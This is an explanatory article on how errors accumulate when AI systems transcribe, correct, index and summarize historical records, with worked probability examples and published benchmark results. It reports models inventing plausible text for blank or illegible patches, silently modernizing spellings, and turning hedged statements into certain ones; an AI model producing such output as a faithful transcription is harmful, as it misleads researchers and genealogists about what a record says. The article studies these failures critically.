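# Cumulative error when AI transcribes and summarizes historical and archival records

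## How a document or recording becomes machine-readable text

Archives, libraries and genealogy companies use artificial intelligence to transcribe scanned pages and sound recordings, correct older machine transcriptions, and write index entries, summaries and catalogue descriptions. These steps usually run in sequence, each working from the output of the one before. Later steps therefore process early mistakes as if they were part of the source, and add mistakes of their own. Cumulative error is the resulting difference between the original and the final text.

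Here, a record is the original document or recording that an archive keeps as evidence, or a faithful image or audio copy of it. Machine text is anything a computer system derives from a record, including transcriptions, corrections, index entries and summaries. Misreading a record does not change it, so anyone who opens the record can check the machine text against it.

Errors in the machine text matter because people mostly reach records through it. LIBER's *Automatic Text Recognition (OCR/HTR)*, a guide from the association of European research libraries, describes digitized images without searchable text as missing an important layer of access. Libraries also draw on the text for names and subjects in their catalogues, and researchers mine it in bulk. A search engine compares a query only with the machine text. If the software has misread a surname, a search for that name will miss the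 page, and the person searching will have no reason to open the image. Someone who does find the page may read only the transcription.

### One page, from scan to summary

An invented page of burials from an English parish register of 1742 can serve as an example. It has about 1,500 characters of handwriting, in columns that the clerk ruled himself. One line reads "Mary Hewett, widdow, of the Mill", with "pauper" in the margin beside it.

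| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Works from the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and clean-up | The paper page | A straightened image | Yes |
| Layout detection | The image | Positions of columns, rows and lines, and their reading order | Yes |
| Transcription | The image of each line | "Mary Hewett, widdow, of the Mill" | Yes |
| Post-correction | The transcribed text | Repaired text | Usually not |
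| Name extraction | The repaired text | "Mary Hewett", labelled as a person | No |
| Indexing | Labelled names and dates | Hewett, Mary; burial; 1742; link to the page | No |
| Summary | The repaired text, the index, or both | "Burials for 1742, including a widow from the mill" | Usually not |

*Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) sets out much the same order as the traditional pipeline, with name extraction as an optional last stage. Some archival systems go further, such as the one in *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), which also links the names it finds to known entities and indexes the result, all without human involvement.

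*Creating a Historical Migration Dataset from Finnish Church Records, 1800–1920* (Vesalainen, Kanerva and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case close to the invented one. The project processed about 200,000 images of parish moving records into more than six million entries. Its software first locates six points on each open book, the four corners and the two ends of the fold, and straightens the two pages separately. Other models find the table and its cells. A classifier then sorts the cells by whether they contain one line of writing, several lines, nothing, or a repetition mark, which means the entry repeats the row above. Only the cells with writing go on to handwriting recognition.

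The year needed special treatment because clerks tended to write it once, at the top of a page. The team gave the raw recognized years to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked for the most likely sequence through the book, so that "19/4" could become 1914. This improved on the raw readings. But the model received only the sequence of years, not the page images, so it could not distinguish a misreading from a year the clerk really did write out of sequence.

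Once the pipeline stops using the page image, it can't recover what the early steps missed. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that in systems that cut a page into regions before transcribing it, later assembly cannot restore a region that layout detection missed. If the column finder overlooks the margin of the 1742 page, "pauper" will be missing from the transcript and from anything produced from it.

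Some newer designs keep the page image available after transcription. In the pipeline of *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026), a classic recognizer transcribes the printed page, then a second model with access to the page image sorts the text into records and fields. Automatic checks then flag suspicious places, such as unbalanced brackets or gaps in the numbering, for a proofreader to check first.

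### Three kinds of recognition system

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of printed or typed text into characters. Handwriting recognition (HTR) does the same for handwriting, and archives use "automatic text recognition" to cover both. For most of the past decade, the standard design for historical material has processed one line at a time (Kiessling, 2026, *A Free Lunch?*). A neural network divides the image of the line into narrow vertical slices. For each slice, it computes a probability for every character in a fixed alphabet and for a "blank" symbol, which indicates that the slice adds no new character.

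A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns the slices into text. It merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, the slices "HH-e-w-ee-t-t" become "Hewett", but without the last dash they would become "Hewet". Many slice sequences produce the same word, and *Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, calls these the word's valid alignments. Training raises their combined probability, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins and ends.

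This design ties the output closely to the page, because the text can't have more characters than the line has slices or contain a character outside the alphabet. (The default settings of PP-OCRv6, a compact modern recognizer, allowed 40 slices per line, and Kiessling had to lift that limit for historical writing.) Even so, recognizers with recurrent layers, which pass information along the line, pick up an implicit bias towards the language of their training data, as *General Detection-based Text Line Recognition* (2024) points out.

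A vision-language model generates its text instead. In the description by Li and colleagues, an image encoder converts the page into a series of numerical "visual tokens", a connecting layer translates those into the format of a large language model, and the language model writes the transcription one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image and on everything written so far:

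P(text | image) = P(token 1 | image) × P(token 2 | image, token 1) × P(token 3 | image, tokens 1–2) × …

Such a model can take in a whole page without a separate step for finding lines, and mistakes in that step cause a good share of the errors in historical work. It can also use the rest of a sentence to make out a faded word. GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models of this type, and developers have trained many smaller ones for documents alone. However, this design removes the hard limit on output. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two classic recognizers on printed Greek and Arabic books. Only the vision-language models ever repeated text endlessly or put Latin letters into Arabic lines.

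A tool's name isn't enough to tell you which design it uses. The handwriting model in the Finnish project, for example, pairs an image encoder with a decoder that generates text. Vesalainen and colleagues kept empty cells out of its input because it could invent content for them.

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. A neural network then maps these measurements to text, using either CTC or a decoder that generates words from the sound and the words already written. Deciding who is speaking and where each turn ends serves the same purpose as layout detection on a page. A generating decoder can invent words during silence or tape hiss, just as a vision-language model can invent text for a blank page.

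### Why a likely word appears where nothing is legible

A rule from probability theory shows how this happens:

P(word | context, image) is proportional to P(image | word) × P(word | context)

The last factor is how likely each reading is based on language alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Hewitt" is 9 times as likely as "Hewett" because it is the more common name. If the ink is sharp and fits an *e* fifty times better than an *i*, the odds are 50 to 9 for "Hewett", or about 85%. If the ink has faded and fits an *e* only three times better, the odds are 9 to 3 for "Hewitt", or 75%, even though the ink is still a better match for "Hewett". If a blot covers the letter, the image fits both names equally well, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 for "Hewitt". All three cases produce a clean, well-spelled surname, so a reader can't tell from the transcript which case it was.

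Vision-language models do not carry out this sum explicitly, but their behavior fits the pattern. A model has to produce some next token, and it will output "[illegible]", or nothing at all, only if training has made that probable enough. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) found in *olmOCR 2* that a bug had removed every blank page from the training data of their earlier model, which then made up text when given a blank page. After they fixed the bug and retrained, the overall benchmark score was still 78.5, so the benchmark did not detect the problem.

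Telling a model to mark unreadable text does not reliably stop it from inventing words. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, gave models this instruction and tested them on microfilmed papers from the Uruguayan dictatorship. On a patch with no recoverable writing, most of the models they compared still produced plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests they came from learned language patterns and not from the film.

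AI transcription can also change text that is clearly legible. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) printed pages with deliberately scrambled but legible words and checked whether "prbolem" came back as "problem". Of the mistakes that olmOCR 2 made on scrambled words, 59% restored the ordinary word. The figure was zero for two classic recognizers, but also for Gemini 3 Flash, so not every vision-language model does this.

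Lee and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. It gave scrambled words more attention than intact ones, so it had not overlooked them. It rewrote a scrambled word almost only when its internal representation of that word stayed close to that of the real one. This happened mostly with short words, which include many surnames. The model rewrote 8 to 10% of scrambled words of four to six letters and none of eight or more.

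I would not lean too hard on the idea that a fluent mistake means the model disregarded the page.

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the image. In Greek, whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than letter confusions did for olmOCR 2, but more for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Character and word error rates

To score a transcription, evaluators compare it with ground truth, a transcription that people have verified. They count the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other. With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N characters in the ground truth, the character error rate is

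CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) applies the formula for the character error rate (CER) to words. OCR-D, a German project for the recognition of historical prints, illustrates CER with "ſind", spelled with the old long *s* and misread as "fmd". Correcting the misreading takes three changes and the original word has four characters, so the CER is 3/4, or 75%. Insertions can push the rate past 100%, since a model that invents text may add more characters than the page contains. OCR-D therefore uses a variant that divides the number of errors by the errors plus the correct characters.

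If the software writes "Hewitt" for "Hewett" on the 1742 page, it makes one substitution in 1,500 characters, a CER of about 0.07%. If the page has 250 words, the WER is 0.4%. Both error rates are very low, but the transcription names the wrong person. A second transcription that drops ten commas and gets every name right has a CER of 0.67%, ten times higher. Heigl (2020) notes in *CER?*, a post from an archive project at Greifswald, that a missing comma counts as a whole error but doesn't disturb readers or search engines. The error rate can also mislead when every letter is correct, because software that reads straight across two columns puts the words in the wrong order, and the comparison then counts errors throughout.

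### Four ways to depart from the page

A recognition error is a misreading caused by the appearance of the writing, as when a broken *e* turns "Hewett" into "Hewctt". A hallucination is plausible text that the image contradicts or does not support, such as "labourer" where a blot covers a man's trade. Normalization changes spelling, punctuation or wording to a standard form, often without noting the change, as when "widdow" becomes "widow". An omission leaves out text that is in the source, such as the word "pauper" written in a margin.

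"Hewctt" looks wrong, but the other three look normal, and the output alone often won't show which kind of error it contains. "Hewitt" could be a recognition error, if the *e* was faint and closed up, or a model could equally have replaced a clear but rarer spelling with the usual one, and only the image can show which happened.

Models also correct misspellings inconsistently. Gardella and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees) but left "permamentes" alone. Some models added names to lists of people even where the writing was clear, which is among the most serious transcription errors in an archive of state repression.

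### Letter-for-letter and reading texts

Whether "widow" is an error depends on the purpose of the transcription. A diplomatic transcription reproduces the source letter for letter, including its spellings, abbreviations and mistakes. A reading text expands the abbreviations and modernizes the spelling and punctuation to make the source easier to read.

Historians of language, editors, lawyers and anyone trying to tell one family from another need the diplomatic version. *FP-THD* (2026), which describes a transcription system for historical pages, argues for keeping ligatures, archaic spellings and handwritten annotations because they give researchers context. The reading text is better for a general reader or a school class. Search works better with both versions, since a query for "widow" will miss "widdow" unless the two spellings are linked.

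The choice between diplomatic and modernized transcription also changes the scores. A system that outputs "sind" for "ſind" has a CER of 25% against a diplomatic ground truth and 0% against a modernized one. Li and colleagues accept normalization in OCR as long as it follows a declared convention. Without that declaration, or provenance data on what produced the text and who checked it, a reader who finds "widow" in the transcription cannot know whether the clerk wrote it.

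## How errors accumulate from one step to the next

If a recognizer gets 98% of characters right and its errors are independent of each other, its chance of getting a whole word right is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of letters. For an eight-letter name such as "Margaret", that is 0.98⁸, or 85%. For the 32 characters of "Mary Hewett, widdow, of the Mill", it is 52%, so even a character error rate of 2% would put a mistake in nearly half the entries of that length.

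Accuracy rates multiply across steps. If every name passes through transcription, post-correction and indexing, and these steps handle 98%, 95% and 97% of names correctly, then about 90% of the names in the index will be correct (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97). An archive that tested each step separately would find an accuracy of at least 95% each time, even though about one name in ten in the index would be wrong.

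### When errors are not independent

Real transcription errors cluster, because a stain or a change of clerk affects many letters at once. Suppose that nine lines in ten are clean, with 0.5% of characters wrong, and every tenth line is damp-damaged, with 15.5% wrong. The average error rate is 2%, but 89% of eight-letter names are transcribed correctly, more than if the errors were spread evenly, because several mistakes in one name produce only one wrong name. The harm therefore falls on fewer people, and about two thirds of the wrong names are in the damaged lines, where three names in four are wrong.

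Whether the steps make mistakes on the same names matters less than one might expect. If the three steps in the example all fail on the same names, the final accuracy is 95%, that of the worst step. If they never fail on the same name, it is 90%. Multiplying the three accuracies gives a result very close to the lower figure, so the product is a cautious estimate as long as no mistake causes others and no step corrects earlier mistakes.

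One mistake can cause others. In the Finnish parish records, a misread place name can carry over into a whole run of rows if repetition marks follow it.

A later step can correct a mistake if something in the text reveals it. "Hewctt" is not a name, and a burial dated 1472 is out of place among entries for 1742, so post-correction has a fair chance of fixing either. But nothing in the text shows that "Hewitt" is wrong. Name extraction will label it as a person, the index will list Mary under the wrong spelling, and the summary may repeat the error.

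### When correction helps and when it does harm

A simple model shows how repairs and new mistakes balance. Let e be the share of words that are wrong before a correction pass. The pass repairs a share r of the wrong words and damages a share i of the right ones, which is its rate of overcorrection. Afterwards the share of wrong words is

e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)i

The first term is the wrong words that the pass failed to repair, and the second is the right words that it spoiled. The two effects cancel when er = (1 − e)i, which gives a break-even error rate of

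e = i / (r + i)

A corrector that repairs 60% of wrong words and damages 0.5% of right ones can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how many errors the text already has. In a text of 10,000 words with 2% errors, it repairs 120 of the 200 wrong words and damages 49 of the other 9,800, which leaves 129 errors, or 1.3%. In a text of the same length with 0.4% errors, it repairs 24 of the 40 wrong words but damages about 50 right ones, and the error rate rises to 0.66%. The second text has too few wrong words for the repairs to offset the damage. At these rates, the corrector adds more errors than it removes whenever the initial error rate is below about 0.83%.

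*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any added language model call. The repair rate must exceed the damage rate multiplied by the ratio of correct items to incorrect ones. That ratio is 19 when 95% of items are correct and 249 when 99.6% are. At 99.6%, even a corrector that repaired every error would add more errors than it removed if it damaged more than one correct word in 249.

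Scores from before and after a correction pass don't show how often the corrector spoils right answers or how often it repairs wrong ones. Reitich reanalyzes a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 might have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones. Similarly, if an archive publishes only its error rates before and after post-correction, readers can't tell how many good readings the corrector replaced.

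Running the same pass again does not keep improving the text. If r and i stay constant, the error rate moves towards the break-even point from either side:

| Correction passes | Text that starts at 2% error | Text that starts at 0.4% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 1.29% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 0.76% |
| 3 | 0.90% | 0.80% |
| Many | 0.83% | 0.83% |

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this. It derives an equivalent formula for models that answer a question again after seeing their last answer. Over five rounds, with eight models and eight sets of questions, the measured accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. When the researchers changed the starting accuracy, it still converged on the same final level.

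Historical text doesn't fit the model exactly, because the repair rate depends on how many errors the text contains. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), all four correcting models gained most from a rough OCR draft when its character error rate was 50% or lower, and none gained significantly when it was above 90%. Both rates also depend on which recognizer made the errors. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) describes a corrector that improved the output of the OCR program whose errors it had learned from, but had no effect on other programs' output or made it worse.

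Automatic correctors also vary widely in how many new errors they introduce. On the same Uzbek texts, *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counted 1,132 new character errors from a general language model and 84 from a small model trained for the task. In one test in *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (2025), an automatic corrector introduced more errors than it removed.

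A second correction pass can help less than the first, because the errors that survive the first pass are usually the hard ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by separating errors that a checker can detect from errors that it can't. Correction removes only the detectable errors, so the error rate can't fall below the rate of undetectable ones. Suppose that in the text with 2% errors, the 60% that the first pass repaired were all the detectable ones, and that the words it damaged look normal. A second pass then has nothing to repair. If it still damages 0.5% of the correct words, the error rate rises to 1.8%, whereas the simple model predicted a fall to 1.0%.

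Like the WER, the formula counts every wrong word equally. If a corrector changes the misreading "Hewctt" to "Hewitt", which is also wrong, the error rate stays the same, although the mistake is now much harder to notice.

### Why text alone cannot restore the page

Post-correction usually works without the page image, which limits what it can achieve. Information theory expresses the limit as the data-processing inequality. Let X be what the clerk wrote, Y the transcription and Z the corrected text. If the corrector produces Z from Y alone, then

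I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing the transcription can preserve or lose information about the page, but can't add any.

Suppose a county's transcribed registers contain "Hewitt" a hundred times, but the clerks actually wrote "Hewett" in ten of those places. If the surrounding text offers no clue, a language model correcting the text alone cannot tell which ten are wrong. Its best policy is to change none of them, which leaves ten errors. Reducing that number requires checking the images, not a better language model.

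The inequality limits information, but a later step can still reduce errors. A corrector that turns "Hewctt" into "Hewett" lowers the error rate because the garbled form still contained enough of the name to identify it. Knowledge of English surnames makes such guesses better on average, but it is knowledge of what clerks usually wrote, not what this clerk wrote. A second record of the same woman, such as her marriage entry, is new evidence about the name, so a corrector that uses it is no longer working from Y alone.

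Giving a model the original again removes the limit but doesn't guarantee a better reading. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to chains of language models, with the caveat that the inequality compares the intermediate messages with all the information in the original, and a model may use only part of that information. If a model handles a long or noisy original badly, it may do better with a good intermediate text.

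In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose on mathematics problems when later stages can't see the original problem. They split the work into stages, each a separate call to a model. In one version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also received the original problem. In the worst case, four stages run on gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 15.0% without the problem and 55.5% with it. A single call that did all the work reached 79.5%. On another set of problems, supplying a copy with nearly all the words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

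They also tested which stage should get the original again if only one could. On all seven models they tried, giving it to the stage after the one that dropped information worked better than giving it to the stage before. By analogy, if an archive's pipeline loses detail during indexing, the page image is most useful to the step that writes the summary from the index.

The wording of a single instruction also made a large difference. One stage listed the quantities in a problem. When Bu and colleagues added an instruction to keep "every relationship stated between them", gemma-3-12B's loss of accuracy fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. An index can lose relationships in the same way if it lists the people, trades and places on a page without recording which belong together.

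### The comparison with manuscript copying

Scribes passed on one another's mistakes for centuries, and the scholars who edit their texts have a method for tracing them. *Interning in the ISAW Library* (Burns and Liu, 2026), a post from New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World, compares OCR mistakes with scribal ones. Liu, a Latin student, corrected OCR text from a Renaissance encyclopedia of animals line by line against the scans. The same misreadings recurred, such as *f* for the long *s*, and Liu came to know them as a "dialect of OCR errors".

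Textual critics use shared errors to work out how copies are related. If two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake, one that two scribes are unlikely to make independently, they probably descend from a common ancestor that had the mistake, or one is a copy of the other. They therefore count as a single witness to the original on that passage. Shared correct readings don't show this relationship, since any careful copy would have them.

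Shared errors in uncorrected OCR can reveal a common source. If three genealogy websites list a "Mary Hewctt", they almost certainly took her from the same transcription. Once a language model has changed "Hewctt" to "Hewitt", that evidence is lost. Three websites with "Hewitt" might share a source, they might have used three models that each substituted the more common name, or the clerk might have written "Hewitt" in the original record. A researcher who takes their agreement as confirmation could be counting one error three times. Textual critics had the same problem with scribes who improved what they copied without noting the changes.

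Invented passages can be easier to trace than normalized spellings. Models tended to produce different words for the same unreadable patch of the Uruguayan microfilm, so two transcriptions that share an invented phrase probably have a common origin. But someone has to check the image first to know that the phrase was invented.

### Chains of paraphrase and translation

Researchers have studied accumulation directly by having language models rewrite a text many times, each time from the previous version. These experiments are named after the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. An early one, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), ran chains of 50 rewrites with six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. It used 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration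 from it, or continue it. It measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or abusive language) at each step.

Texts that started with very different values often drifted towards similar ones, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. They located each attractor by fitting a line, final value = a + s × starting value, and calculating the point a/(1 − s), at which a further chain would leave the value unchanged. The correction model above has the same form, with i/(r + i) as its fixed point. The pull towards attractors was weakest when the task was to rephrase the text and strongest when it was to continue it.

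Toxicity fell quickly to about zero. That could matter for court papers and police files, where abusive language may be part of the evidence. However, the experiment did not test whether facts were preserved, and no ordinary archival pipeline rewrites a text 50 times.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured factual accuracy over repeated translation. The study used passages of 100 to 200 words, 150 each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. A model translated each passage from English into another language and back 100 times. The main models were small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged what share of the statements in each new version the original supported.

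One text translated repeatedly through Thai began as a story about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell from the lorry onto a passing car. By the hundredth round, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. On news articles, Llama lost facts roughly four times as fast when the intermediate language was Thai as when it was French.

Some of these chains leveled off, for two very different reasons. When Mohamed and colleagues combined several languages and models in one chain, the original supported only 5 to 8% of the statements after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. The decline slowed because there was hardly anything left to lose. (Each of those rounds contained three or five translations, so ten rounds meant at least 30.)

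When Llama repeatedly translated text into French and back with its temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) set almost to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. This is what one would expect if the text had reached a form that translated back into itself. More restrictive instructions also reduced the loss.

An archive would normally translate its catalogue once, so the first few rounds are the relevant ones. The models are also far weaker than current ones.

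*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behavior, reports that the decay in telephone-game experiments vanishes or reverses under a stricter design. It also criticizes simulations in which models without memory merely paraphrase messages. These objections are a good reason not to treat the chains as models of human rumor. They matter less for archival pipelines, which usually do consist of programs without memory, each processing the previous one's output.

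### Growing certainty

A rewritten sentence can keep all the original's facts and still express more certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Each model then paraphrased its own output until it had made five versions. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each version with the original and judged which expressed more certainty. On a sample of sentence pairs, it agreed with the consensus of 129 human raters more closely than the average rater did.

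The scientific sentences changed little after the first paraphrase, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed nearly the same for every model, so the errors did not cancel out.

The radiology sentences had about three times as many words of doubt, such as "may" and "suggests", which gave the models more chances to weaken or drop one. This may explain the difference, according to the study.

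Catalogue descriptions are probably closer to the radiology reports. They concern particular objects and often contain "possibly", "attributed to" or "about 1742". A letter "possibly in the vicar's hand" could become a letter by the vicar after a summary or two, with no new evidence. The effect may be weaker in longer texts. When the models rewrote whole radiology findings, only 2 to 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty, though Belem and colleagues validated that measurement less fully.

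The usual remedies had mixed results. Removing randomness from word choice, which had steadied the French translation chains, increased the distortion of certainty. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the same level of certainty cut the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%, with increases and decreases in certainty then about equally common.

### Long series of edits

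More capable models also accumulate errors when reorganizing a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including genealogy. Each model made a change and then reversed it, for example by splitting an account book into separate files by expense type and then merging them. A model that made no errors would restore the original. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, by a measure designed for each type of document. Four models continued to 100 edits, and their losses did not level off.

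These results don't fit the simple multiplication rule. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first pair of edits. Ten independent losses of that size would leave 0.943¹⁰, or 56%, but its actual score was 71.5%. The rule also doesn't explain why GPT 5 finished at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%, when both scored about 91% after the first pair.

Models often reproduced a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lost ten points or more in a single round. These sudden failures caused about 80% of the total damage, and an archive that tests a pipeline on only a few pages could easily miss them. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

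Splitting and merging files is more demanding than correcting spelling, and most archival text goes through fewer than 20 edits. Models were also improving fast. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% on the test, while the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%.

### Relays that only have to copy

Models can lose very little information when they are told only to pass everything on. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs, each with twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. The first model in a chain restated the whole brief, the next restated that message without seeing the brief, and so on for six steps. Some chains used free prose, and others used stricter formats, including a fixed set of labeled fields.

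DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, preserved at least 97% of the facts through all six steps in every format, and most of the small loss came in the first restatement. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. When the small model used labeled fields, a fifth of the facts were missing or wrong after the first step, but less than 5 percentage points more were lost over the next five. Free prose lost 22 points over those same five steps.

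Entering a burial in the fields of an index resembles that first step, so it is probably worth checking index entries against the page when the software creates them.

Zeng also planted an error to see whether later steps would remove it. After the third step in the small model's chains, a program replaced one person's name with another plausible name wherever it appeared. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about equally often. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts.

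No model could have worked out the right name from the message, because nothing else in the brief implied it. The same problem arises with a surname that appears only once in a list of burials, because nothing else in the list implies the correct spelling.

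## Tests of AI transcription from page images

Later steps seldom correct a misread name, so much depends on the accuracy of the first transcription. In the best published results, AI systems get fewer than 2% of characters wrong on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and fewer than 1% on clean newspaper print. On other languages, older scripts and crowded pages, the same systems can get from 10% to more than 50% wrong. Even when the average error rate is low, a few pages can be almost useless.

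### English handwriting from 2024 to 2026

A group at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada has tested successive models on the same pages since 2024, so its results show progress fairly directly. For *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) assembled 50 pages of letters, diaries, memoranda and legal papers in 33 different hands. The pages were written in English between 1761 and 1827, and most concern the North American fur trade. About a quarter of the images came from microfilm, and 11 were taken with phones or similar cameras.

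As far as the group knew, nobody had put these pages online, which mattered because a model may have seen well-known documents during training. In early trials with famous online collections, Gemini returned a code instead of a transcription for nearly every page. Google uses that code when an answer might reproduce training data. Models also made far fewer errors on those pages than on the unpublished ones.

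The group calculates error rates both strictly, counting every difference from the ground truth, and leniently, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation.

| System | Tested | Strict CER | Strict WER | Lenient CER | Lenient WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Transkribus Titan | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
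| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.3% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.7% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Transkribus is the program that historians use most for handwriting, and Titan was its best general model in 2024. (The lenient rates for 2024 also forgave corrected spellings, such as "employed" for "employ'd", so those columns are not strictly comparable across years.)

The 2025 figures come from Humphries's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro cost about one US cent a page and produced almost the same text on each of ten runs. It did best with its "thinking" set to the minimum. In 61% of its errors, it replaced what was on the page with something more probable, usually by changing capitals, punctuation or spelling. Names and numbers accounted for 6% of errors. If that share applies to the strict word errors, there was about one wrong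 name or number every two pages. Humphries found no invented passages.

In a follow-up post, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), Humphries puts Gemini 3 at four to five errors a page, excluding capitalization and punctuation, but the count later in the post, 139 errors in 10,060 words, works out at just under three a page. For 33 of those errors, two other models both made the same mistake. About a third of the 33 were modernized or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Models from different companies can therefore share a tendency to substitute the usual spelling, which makes their agreement on a word weaker evidence of a correct transcription than it may seem.

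### How accurate human transcribers are

Humphries describes Gemini 3's results as the level of an expert human, but Humphries and colleagues could find only one study of how well people transcribe old handwriting. In that study, people transcribing early modern Italian manuscripts in an uncommon script got 35 to 43% of words wrong, depending on the counting rules. Professional transcription services guarantee 99% accuracy, but only for clear images and handwriting.

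The other figures that Humphries cites concern typing. In a study from the 1980s, experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and trainees 3.2%. In a 2022 study of 1,301 university students, the rates were around 12 to 21%. All these people were copying typed text, which is easy to read, and about two thirds of human errors in such tasks are mechanical slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key. The studies therefore give little evidence of how accurately people decipher a faded surname.

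People can be much more accurate when they check an existing transcription against the page. For *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) had a second person check 500 lines of the ground truth for a set of eighteenth-century printed books, and the two versions agreed on 99.93% of characters. Print is easier to transcribe than handwriting, though. The comparison with Gemini 3 would be more reliable if several trained readers had independently transcribed Humphries's 50 pages.

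### Other languages, scripts and layouts

Humphries claims expert accuracy only for English. In *METATR*, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) dispute the wider claim that machines have solved text recognition. They tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages, drawn from 17 existing collections. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall, with an average CER of 17.6% on printed pages and 28.5% on handwritten ones, but its results varied greatly between collections. In the table, Azure Layout is a traditional commercial recognizer.

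| Collection | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Azure Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French newspapers, 1925–1930 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Mixed English handwriting | 4.3% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Norwegian letters and diaries, 19th–20th century | 8.3% | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Spanish parish marriage records, 17th century | 20.6% | 18.5% | 32.8% |
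| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.9% |

Each row is based on only 10 or 20 images. Boillet and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a two-sentence instruction, while Humphries's prompt was a full paragraph on preserving spelling and placing marginal notes. They scored whole pages or paragraphs, so text in the wrong order counted as error along with misread letters, which may explain part of the very high error rates for the German records. Even so, a genealogist working on French parish registers should expect an error rate closer to 10% than to Humphries's 1.7%.

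Most of the images (290) come from CHURRO, a larger benchmark of historical pages. Boillet and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate proprietary model in CHURRO's own tests, at 80.9%. More than a third of the transcriptions from one small open model contained major hallucinations, and over 40% had reading-order errors on pages with several columns.

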